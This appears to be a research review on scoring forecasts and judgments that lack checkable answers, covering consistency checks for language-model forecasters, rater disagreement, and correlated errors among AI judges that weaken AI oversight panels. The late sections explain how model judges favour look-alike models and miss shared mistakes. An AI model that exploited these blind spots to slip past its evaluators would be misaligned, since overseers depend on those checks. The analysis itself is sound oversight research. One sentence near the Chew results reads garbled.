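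Organisers cannot always tell in advance which questions will become contested, so they often annul a question afterwards. Forecasters who see this coming will adjust. Suppose a forecaster expects a clear yes with probability 0.4, a clear no with probability 0.2, and annulment with probability 0.4. Annulment adds nothing to the score, so the expected Brier penalty for reporting r is

0.4(1 − r)² + 0.2r².

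This is lowest at r = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67. The best report is the chance of yes given that the organiser scores the question.

Few readers want that number. If the question is about a peace deal, the organiser will probably annul it after a halfway agreement. A reader who cares only about a full treaty wants the chance of yes, which is 0.4. A shipping company may only want to know whether the shooting will stop. If a treaty would certainly stop it, and nine in ten halfway agreements would too, the company wants 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. The published 0.67 is too high for the first reader and too low for the company. It would also be the same if the chances were 4% for yes, 2% for no and 94% for annulment. An organiser could fix this by also asking whether the first question will be annulled. A reader with both forecasts can work out the 0.4 chance of yes and the 0.2 chance of no.

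A 40% chance of annulment also removes 40% of the expected reward for improving a forecast. The worst case is a question that can only resolve yes or be annulled. Suppose a question asks whether a government ran a secret programme, and the organiser will annul it unless documents prove that it did. A forecaster who thinks there is a 2% chance of such proof emerging should still report 100%, because the question is scored only if the answer is yes.

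Metaculus warns question writers to make clear how a question could resolve as No as well as Yes. A question resolves as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because news reports conflict. It is "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's rules don't cover them. Forecasters get no score in either case, mainly because scoring them could be unfair. If two people read the rules carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, a ruling gives one of them a bad score through no fault of their own.

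Metaculus also deliberately annuls conditional questions whose condition is not met. Readers of these questions want to know how likely the outcome is if the condition is met. For questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site, however, Metaculus tries to avoid an ambiguous result by appointing a Resolution Council, one or more named people with authority to decide.

### A market on the best AI model

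Forecasters can decline contested questions too. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days. They dropped a market called "What will be the top AI model this month?" It would resolve to yes if a particular Claude model was top-ranked at 10 a.m. on April 30, 2026, but its rules did not specify which ranking to use. Well-known rankings can differ on any given day, so the result depended on which one Kalshi chose. Gu and colleagues concluded that no outside fact could settle it.

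Later versions of the market named the LM Arena leaderboard, which made the question clear. But LM Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, so traders now forecast a tally of contested judgments, although the tally is public.

The agent finished with $360.67, a return of 80%, or 24% without its three best and three worst trades. Those figures measure its skill only on the markets it was allowed to trade. Gu and colleagues had also excluded markets on whether a public figure would mention some topic, because earlier data showed that language models forecast them poorly. That was sensible for a trading test, but a forecaster who is allowed to leave out unclear questions can also leave out difficult ones, which makes a good record weaker evidence of skill.

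### Consistency checks

An organiser can check whether forecasts on unscored questions are consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for AI systems whose answers people cannot grade. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A model that breaks this rule has made at least one bad forecast, though the check cannot show which.

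The method also works on judgments. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether suspects should get bail, and found that adding crimes to a suspect's record sometimes made bail more likely. People who disagree about who deserves bail can still agree that this is a mistake. Similarly, if a model judge approves a memo, then rejects it after someone corrects a sum, we know the judge has failed without having to decide whether the memo is sound.

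De Finetti's betting argument gives a way to measure such violations in money. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. One set of answers gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a moderate fall, 0.3833 for a moderate rise, and 0.8167 for a moderate move in either direction. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. A trader can buy $1 tickets on the fall and the rise for $0.7833, sell a ticket on the combined range for $0.8167, and keep the $0.0334 difference whatever the stock does.

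| What the stock does | Trader collects | Trader pays out | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fall | $1 | $1 | $0.0334 |
| Moderate rise | $1 | $1 | $0.0334 |
| Anything else | $0 | $0 | $0.0334 |

The model loses in every case. Andrews and Sarkar measure inconsistency by the largest profit a trader could guarantee for each dollar of stakes. Here that is about 1.1 cents, because the profit is spread over three $1 tickets.

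Real market prices can contain the same kind of mistake. In January 2026, Kalshi's prices implied that Dallas was more likely to get over three inches of rain that month than over two. Gu and colleagues report that Gemini 3 identified the inconsistency and gave the market's prices less weight. The inconsistency was a reason to distrust the prices, but improving the forecast took weather data that showed which price was wrong. Dallas had recorded 0.48 inches by January 23, yet "above 2 inches" was trading at $0.98. The final total was less than two inches.

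### How well consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasters built from eight language models against ten consistency rules and compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on questions whose answers were known. These are some of the correlations when violations are measured by the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting them. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

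| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same forecast for a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of violations gave higher overall correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters who did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have made the method look too good. They also point out that better models tend to be better at everything. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. By the profit measure, the ten rules together correlated with Brier scores only slightly more strongly than MMLU error rates did.

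Andrews and Sarkar found closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.91 between their rankings of 15 models by consistency and by accuracy. The models differed much more in consistency than in accuracy. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 to 19.9 cents per dollar, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Most of the differences in accuracy used to calculate the correlation were too small to be statistically clear.

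A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and badly wrong, because the rules only restrict how forecasts relate to one another. Answering 50% to everything passes several of the ten checks. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. On the memo, A's 0.9 for "sound" is consistent with 0.1 for "unsound", and B's 0.7 is consistent with 0.3. The organiser could not determine from any check on those answers whether A or B is the better forecaster.

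Models can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers until a trader could no longer exploit them. It followed the rules used for the adjustment more closely, but did not reliably improve on other rules or on real outcomes. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, the model they studied most closely became almost fully consistent. A model can make its answers consistent when related questions appear together, so organisers learn more by asking them separately. Simple consistency checks may not separate good models from bad ones at all, since most of the models evaluated in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) do very well on two basic ones.

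Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. They used a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 and a news search. Moving its answers to the nearest consistent set improved its Brier score by only 2.8%, and asking a language model not trained for the task to reconcile them made the score 4.0% worse. They then trained a small model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. That improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% for a version that was not given the reasoning.

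But Yuan and colleagues had trained the small model partly on the real outcomes of earlier questions, and contested questions have no such outcomes. Training on outcomes can also make models more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding that training models on forecasting outcomes reduces the profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies.

### Training on tasks with automatic checks

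Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes its reward from a verifier, usually a program that compares the final answer with a known one. Developers use it heavily for mathematics and code. The verifier can make mistakes, but the reward doesn't depend on a judge's taste. If the skills learned this way carried over to essays and advice, developers could train models without any contested judgments.

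Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, offer some support for this. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 27.7% to 53.8% on four mathematics tests, and from 45.7% to 53.2% on four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation. Training the same model to imitate another model's worked solutions cut its average on the low-reasoning tests to 21.1% or 29.0%, depending on the kind of solution.

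More than half of the 7.5-point gain came from one test of conversational question answering. On a test of following instructions, the model improved only from 69.2% to 70.0%. A computer can check the answers on all four tests, so the results show skill spreading from one kind of checkable task to another, but not whether the model also writes better essays.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found the opposite on judged tasks. They compared published models trained mainly on mathematics with their own models of similar size, which they had trained to reason about everyday requests, using a reward model to grade the answers. The mathematics models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average in chat and creative writing. But the two groups differed in many ways. For example, some of the mathematics models had learned by imitation, the method that did so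 much damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, removed most of those differences. In each run they trained the same four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts with the same method, changing only which prompts they used and the source of the reward. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended answers and score a model by how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's.

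| Training | Mathematics test | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, graded by a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, graded by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Half checked mathematics, half graded chat | 81.0% | 46.5% | 76.3% |

These results partly support both sides. Training on mathematics, with a program checking the answers, produced 45% of the improvement that chat training did on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. That is a lot of transfer for a model that had practised no conversation, although some of it may be no more than learning to give an orderly answer. But the remaining gap is large, and skill transferred more fully from chat to mathematics. The model trained only on graded chat almost matched the mathematics-trained model on this mathematics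 test and was a little behind on harder competition problems.

The judge in both open-ended tests was an AI model. A reward model trained on people's preferences may teach habits that such a judge scores highly, which could explain part of the advantage of chat training. Testing whether skill has spread to judged work also requires someone to judge that work, so researchers still face the original problem of how to score it. The models in all three experiments were small, and larger ones may transfer more skill.

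### The questions left out

The main objection to scoring only what can be checked is that the questions left out often matter most. A government wants to know whether a peace will last, and a reader wants to know whether a memo is sound. This rule would also leave most of the tasks that call for scalable oversight unsupervised.

The unscored questions are also not a random sample. They tend to involve mixed evidence or conflicting values, which call for different skills from reading a price chart. Suppose an organiser scores 60 clear questions out of 100, and the answers to the other 40 become known years later. A's average Brier score is 0.10 on the clear questions and 0.35 on the others, while B's is 0.14 and 0.25. A is ahead on the organiser's records, but B has the better average over all 100 questions, 0.18 against A's 0.20.

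The usual reply is to find a proxy question, a checkable one whose answer says something about the question people care about. Suppose policies based on sound memos stay within budget 80% of the time, and those based on unsound memos 30% of the time. If p is a forecaster's probability that the memo is sound, the best forecast for the budget question is

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The proxy is in effect another judge, with e0 = 0.3 and e1 = 0.2, so a forecast of it has the same form as a forecast of a fallible reviewer's ruling. It is useful because its errors have different causes from a reviewer's. For example, a mistake that nine reviewers in ten miss can still push the policy over budget. Several proxies provide more evidence than one, though the organiser may have to wait years for the results. Starting from even odds, three yes results from independent proxies like this one would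 raise the probability that the memo is sound to 0.95.

Forecasters can also become expert in the proxy instead of the subject. One of the most profitable trades by Gu and colleagues' agent was on whether the US emergency oil reserve would stand above 415 million barrels on April 1, 2026. The government had announced that it would release 172 million barrels, and the price of yes had dropped to $0.12. The agent found that the official report counted the oil at 7 a.m. on Fridays, and that the first contracts had been awarded only that Friday. It bought 81 yes contracts and sold them a day later at $0.87, for a profit of $60.75. The forecast was excellent, but it relied on knowing when officials measure the reserve, and would have been little help to somebody who wanted to know how much oil the country would have left.

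AI developers have similarly collected checkable questions from many subjects, hoping to improve a model generally. One such model, General-Reasoner, was trained on 230,000 prompts in fields that included business and history. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. When they trained on 5,000 questions from that wider collection and used a reward model to grade the whole answer, the score rose to 47.8%.

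## Whether there is a fact behind the disagreement

Correcting for reviewers' mistakes assumes there is a hidden fact, whereas people who would score forecasts against the whole spread of opinion think there is no right answer, or that there are several. The choice changes the ranking, because A has the better average score under the correction, but B does better if the seven-to-three split is itself the outcome.

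### Why the votes cannot decide

Suppose the memo is sound and each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing this. The chance of exactly seven approvals among ten is 27%. Now suppose nobody makes a mistake, but 70% of all possible reviewers approve the memo because they care more about its clarity than its legal risk. If the organiser picks ten reviewers at random, the chance of exactly seven approvals is again 27%. Every other count also has the same probability under both accounts. Asking a thousand reviewers wouldn't help, because about 700 would approve either way. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that more data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two explanations.

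Votes on many memos help only if the organiser makes further assumptions. If the same two error rates apply to every memo, approval should be close to 70% for sound memos and 20% for unsound ones, so a large panel that splits evenly on a memo would be evidence against a hidden fact. But someone who believes in the hidden fact can reply that that memo was unusually hard to judge. The Dawid-Skene method cannot test for a hidden fact either, because it assumes one.

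Repeating the vote has the same weakness. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) describes one task in which agreement between raters was about equally low each time the researchers collected labels. Real differences of opinion could explain this, but a constant error rate would produce it too.

### What each account predicts

To make progress, the organiser has to go back to the reviewers. A third possibility to test is that reviewers had no view of the memo until someone asked, and then formed one from whatever came to mind.

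| Test | Reviewers misjudge a fact | Reviewers have different values | Reviewers form a view when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people again | Careless mistakes change, but mistakes from ignorance persist | Answers stay the same | Answers change, especially with new wording |
| Give them more time or evidence | Opinion moves towards one answer | The split stays about the same | Opinion follows whatever the new material emphasises |
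| Let them discuss the memo | Separate groups reach the same answer | People understand each other and still disagree | Groups reach different answers, depending on what comes up first |
| Ask for reasons | Some people withdraw their answers after reading other people's reasons | People stand by their answers and cite different priorities | Reasons change along with answers |
| Compare groups | Experts differ from novices | Groups with different priorities differ | Group differences are weak or unstable |

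No single test is enough. For example, a discussion may end in agreement because people found the answer or because they gave in to the majority. Small separate panels can help distinguish the two. Some three-person panels will include one of the few reviewers who spot the fluent memo's buried mistake, and that person will usually be outnumbered. If these panels still usually reject the memo, the minority has probably noticed something real, whereas if they usually approve it, the panels may just be following the majority.

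Comparing groups can also mislead. Lawyers may reject a memo more often than engineers because they worry more about legal risk, or because they noticed a legal error that the engineers missed. The organiser could show the lawyers' objections to the engineers and see whether they change their minds.

### Asking the same people again

Let s be the share of reviewers who approve the memo, and c the share who change their answer when asked again. If they have forgotten their first answer and learned nothing in between, the proportion of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people is

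1 − c / (2s(1 − s)).

For the memo, s is 0.7 and the denominator is 0.42. If every reviewer has an independent 30% chance of error each time, 42% will change their answer and the formula gives 0. If nobody changes, it gives 1. If 10% change, it gives 0.76, so about three quarters of the variation comes from lasting differences between reviewers.

Few researchers collect the data this requires. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a computational linguistics archive reported how consistent annotators were with their own earlier labels. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that measuring this consistency could help explain why annotators disagree.

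Some repeated ratings suggest lasting differences between people. In an experiment described in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of AI responses on five-point scales and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, yet the correlation between different people's ratings was just 0.47 for the overall judgment and 0.45 for meaning. A lasting difference can still come from a mistake, since a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant law will miss the same legal error every time.

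On harder moral choices, people are less consistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who does so 20% of the time will give conflicting answers to a repeated comparison 32% of the time.

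People were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and less so when the choice involved more trade-offs. Many also relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. This may be because they were getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or because they were working out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

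People who judge the same items a second time sometimes move closer to one another. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that two annotators rescored a set of texts for subjectivity. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68, compared with no more than 0.24 between any two annotators the first time. Each annotator's new scores were also closer to the other's new scores than to their own old ones. The two seem to have converged on a standard, though it could be a shared convention rather than a fact about the texts. The researchers had picked many of the texts because the original scores were far apart, so agreement would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

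### Judgments made in the asking

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated political questions months later. Psychologists have since found that people often construct preferences on the spot. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that some of the preferences used to train AI models have the same problem. Raters have to give an answer even if they have no opinion.

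If the memo's reviewers were like this, there might have been seven approvals only because the form asked about the memo's strengths first. Another form might have produced four. The organiser would then have no hidden fact to recover and no stable split to predict.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations. They found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and in 20% of those pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

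They then examined 44 cases in which identical content had received different scores. They attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion, 14 to views formed on the spot, four to problems with the task and one to a real but unsettled preference. Because they selected only cases with differing scores, the figures do not show how many ratings overall lack an opinion behind them. They did not ask the raters about the causes, but inferred them mostly from whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about.

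In PluriHarms, a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. In 17% of the pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The researchers' broader figure, that 36% of PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent, is less informative because more than half of those pairs contained requests they considered unequally harmful.

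Excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. More consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But someone who rates the harm of almost every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so selecting for consistency may partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

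Unstable judgments can still contain useful information. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, using seven labels of their own design. The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement with their earlier work, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels but 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries between segments. In two of the myths, the same label often started one step earlier or later than before.

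That is only one reader, but the memo's reviewers could behave similarly. They might always object to the same paragraph but change their minds about whether it makes the memo unsound. An organiser could then score forecasts of which paragraph they will object to. A reviewer who approves under three of four equivalent wordings also has a measurable leaning, even without a settled opinion.

### Asking for reasons

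Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, found a way to separate mistakes from considered disagreement. Four annotators read 500 pairs of short texts and decided whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could give more than one answer and had to write a sentence explaining each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and said which made sense. The researchers counted an answer as a mistake if none of the annotators who gave it later endorsed their own explanation.

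The first text said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that inserts could cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the second followed from the first, and another thought it contradicted the first. The other two chose neither, because the first text gave no maximum price. In the second round, the first two annotators rejected their own answers.

Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. Removing the rest lowered the average number of different answers per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so mistakes accounted for some of the disagreement but far from all of it. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and to 0.69 when the researchers kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The last increase is weaker evidence of a shared truth, because removing unpopular answers tends to raise agreement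 whether or not they are wrong. The items came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used the same judgments to test whether the annotators shared one truth or each had their own. Their statistical model attributes the variation in whether annotators accepted an answer to four sources.

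| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 |
| How difficult the item was | 0.94 |
| Which judge was assessing whose answer | 0.23 |
| Who gave the answer | 0.02 |

By Chew and colleagues' criteria, the item's difficulty should be by far the largest source if there is a shared truth, and the last two sources should be much larger than difficulty if truths are individual. They found neither pattern but still favour individual truths, partly because some pairs of people consistently accepted each other's reasoning. They also found that annotators were less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items.

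I'd call the result mixed, a reader might fairly conclude, because strict and lenient judges can apply different standards to the same fact.

There were only 16 pairings, and in four of them people judged their own answers, which they may accept more readily. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that shared training or expertise could also explain why some pairs agree, and that their test cannot prove that several answers are valid.

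### What raters of AI answers disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two of the datasets that Fang and colleagues used to compare fractional and majority labels. Not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. Zhang and colleagues read 100 disagreements from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled the causes of 50 new disagreements from each dataset, and their labels agreed moderately. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

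| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

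When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database server, while another began to imitate one. Raters who prefer different answers may disagree only because they read the request differently.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' errors. The table supports this only in part. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, so a large difference in length shows only that length could have mattered. The category "Mistakes in an answer" includes cases where one rater noticed a mistake and another missed it, which is the kind of disagreement error correction is meant to address. The list has no category for careless rating, so the study could not show how often carelessness caused disagreements.

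Forcing raters to choose one answer can also make people with identical views appear to disagree, as in Guerdan and colleagues' rating tasks. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, raters could accept more than one answer, and did so in 70% of cases.

Choosing one winner per prompt also made some answers look much less acceptable than they were. A majority accepted the answers in the first, second and third positions on 79, 80 and 73 prompts, but those answers won only 57, 36 and 14. Answers tied for first place on 41% of prompts, so some of the first answer's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties.

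### Sorting disagreements before scoring them

An organiser can do a lot without settling whether there is a hidden fact behind judgments of soundness in general. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends working out how much of the disagreement in a task is noise before deciding how to handle it. Doing this for each item is probably better, because one task can contain several kinds of disagreement. Causes of disagreement can also interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that ambiguous wording may lead different groups to read the same text in systematically different ways.

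| What the organiser finds | Likely cause | How to score forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change at random on a second reading | Carelessness | Correct for error rates or add reviewers |
| People change their minds when they see a source or a reason | Missed evidence | Use the ruling they give afterwards |
| People understand "sound" differently | Vague wording | Split the question and score each part |
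| Answers persist, and people cite different priorities | Different values | Score the predicted split |
| Answers follow the wording or order of questions | No settled view | Average over wordings, or leave the question unscored |

For the memo, sorting the objections could change which forecaster wins. B leads when the question settles at 0.7. If one of the three dissenters withdraws an objection after checking a figure, the share rises to 0.8 and A and B tie. If all three withdraw, A wins. If all three stand by objections about legal risk, B keeps the lead, and the organiser has learned to ask about legal risk separately.

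Doing this by hand for every item would be expensive, and the automatic methods tested so far do it poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could tell pairs that divided raters from pairs that didn't, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, and models that predict a range of rewards scored between 0.55 and 0.65. An AI judge picked a winner about as often when MultiPref's raters were divided (74% of the time) as when they agreed (73%).

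Detecting disagreement is also easier than identifying its cause. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank 878 annotators' answers by how likely each was to be a mistake. GPT-4, which was given the annotators' explanations, had 46 real mistakes in its top 100, compared with about 15 for a random ranking. Ranking answers by how many other annotators accepted the explanations did about as well, with 47. At least 43 of GPT-4's 54 false alarms were valid answers to items with more than one valid answer, so it often flagged reasoned disagreement as error. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may well do better.

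### What would settle the matter for a given task

A developer could run the tests on a sample of memos before choosing a scoring method for the rest. The case for a hidden fact would be strong if reviewers usually withdrew their objections after seeing the evidence, separate panels reached the same verdict, and that verdict predicted something checkable, such as whether the policy stayed within budget. The last finding matters because panels can also agree just because they share a convention.

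The case for several valid answers would be strong if each reviewer gave the same verdict months later and under equivalent wordings, and if reviewers agreed on what the memo said and what its policy would do but still disagreed on the verdict after reading each other's reasons. Their stated priorities should also predict their verdicts on new memos. If equivalent wordings changed one person's verdict about as often as two people disagreed, the developer would have little reason to train on either a corrected verdict or a predicted split.

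These tests all start from disagreement, so they would not reveal a mistake that every reviewer makes.

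## Whether judges err independently

Adding more judges improves panels, error correction and peer prediction only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. This matters especially for AI judges, because a developer can run ten of them almost as easily as one.

### Ten reviewers who count as fewer than three

Let c be the correlation between two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same memos. If each reviewer's error has variance v, the average error of n reviewers has variance

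(v/n)(1 + (n − 1)c).

Independent reviewers would give v/n. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller panel of independent reviewers, whose size is the effective number of judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

The statistician Leslie Kish published this formula in 1965 for survey samples. If c is 0.3, the memo's ten reviewers count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent reviewers. A thousand would count as only 3.3, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/c.

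As a rough discount, each review then carries 27% of its usual weight. Raising the odds of 339 to the power 0.27 gives 4.8, so the probability that the memo is sound falls from 0.997 to about 0.83.

That figure is approximate because the right answer depends on how the errors overlap as well as on c. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all ten reviewers copy one person's verdict, and that otherwise they judge independently. The correlation is again 0.3, but a seven-to-three split can occur only if nobody copied, so the probability stays at 0.997. Unanimous approval would be weaker evidence, at 0.79, since it probably came from copying. If instead the approval rate varies from memo to memo, following a standard beta distribution with the same correlation, the probability after a seven-to-three split is 0.78.

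### Shared bias and cheap signals

The Dawid-Skene method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose half of all memos are fluent, fluency has nothing to do with soundness, and every reviewer approves 90% of fluent memos and 10% of the others. These reviewers detect soundness no better than chance, but the method will label the fluent memos sound and the others unsound, and estimate that each reviewer is right 90% of the time. If a careful reviewer who ignores fluency joins them, that reviewer's votes will be unrelated to these labels, so the method will give them no weight.

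Peer prediction can also reward a cheap signal that everyone sees, like the page count in the earlier example. Tone works the same way. Under the scheme that pays for agreement minus chance agreement, suppose half of the memos sound confident, whether or not they are sound. Two people who glance at the same memo agree about its tone 95% of the time. These are a reviewer's average scores:

| | Partner reads carefully | Partner judges by tone |
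|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads carefully | 0.12 | 0 |
| Reviewer judges by tone | 0 | 0.45 |

If each point pays $10, two careful readers earn $1.20 each per memo, while two people who judge by tone earn $4.50 each. If careful reading takes $1 worth of effort, the careful readers keep only 20 cents. Either way of judging is stable once both people use it, because anyone who switches alone earns nothing. Paying ten times as much doesn't make careful reading more rewarding than judging by tone, because the careful readers then keep $11 each and the others $45.

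### How often AI models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the overlap was also larger between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

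Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also found that model judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

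A judge can also underrate a system that is more accurate than the judge. Kim and colleagues found that judges gave stronger models too little credit because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. The judges also gave weaker models too much credit, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on 400 pairs of answers where the better one was known. The three leading models were GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

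| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three leading models from different companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The higher correlation doesn't mean that the leading models share more mistakes in total. If two judges have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

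p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Based on the averages in the table, this is about 5% for two of the leading models and 16% for two of the small ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes is common to all of them. When they agree, they are usually right, but a second model's judgment adds little to the first.

### What a panel adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one short text followed from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.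 Dawid-Skene did worse than a simple majority on this dataset and beat it on only one of the four datasets, by 0.8 percentage points.

In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

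A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of e-commerce labels, estimates that its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat each judge individually. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six older models rank one another's answers. The best method of combining their rankings matched human preferences more closely than any single model's ranking did, though less reliably on creative writing. Whether a panel is worth paying for therefore depends on how good its best member is and whether the organiser can identify that member beforehand.

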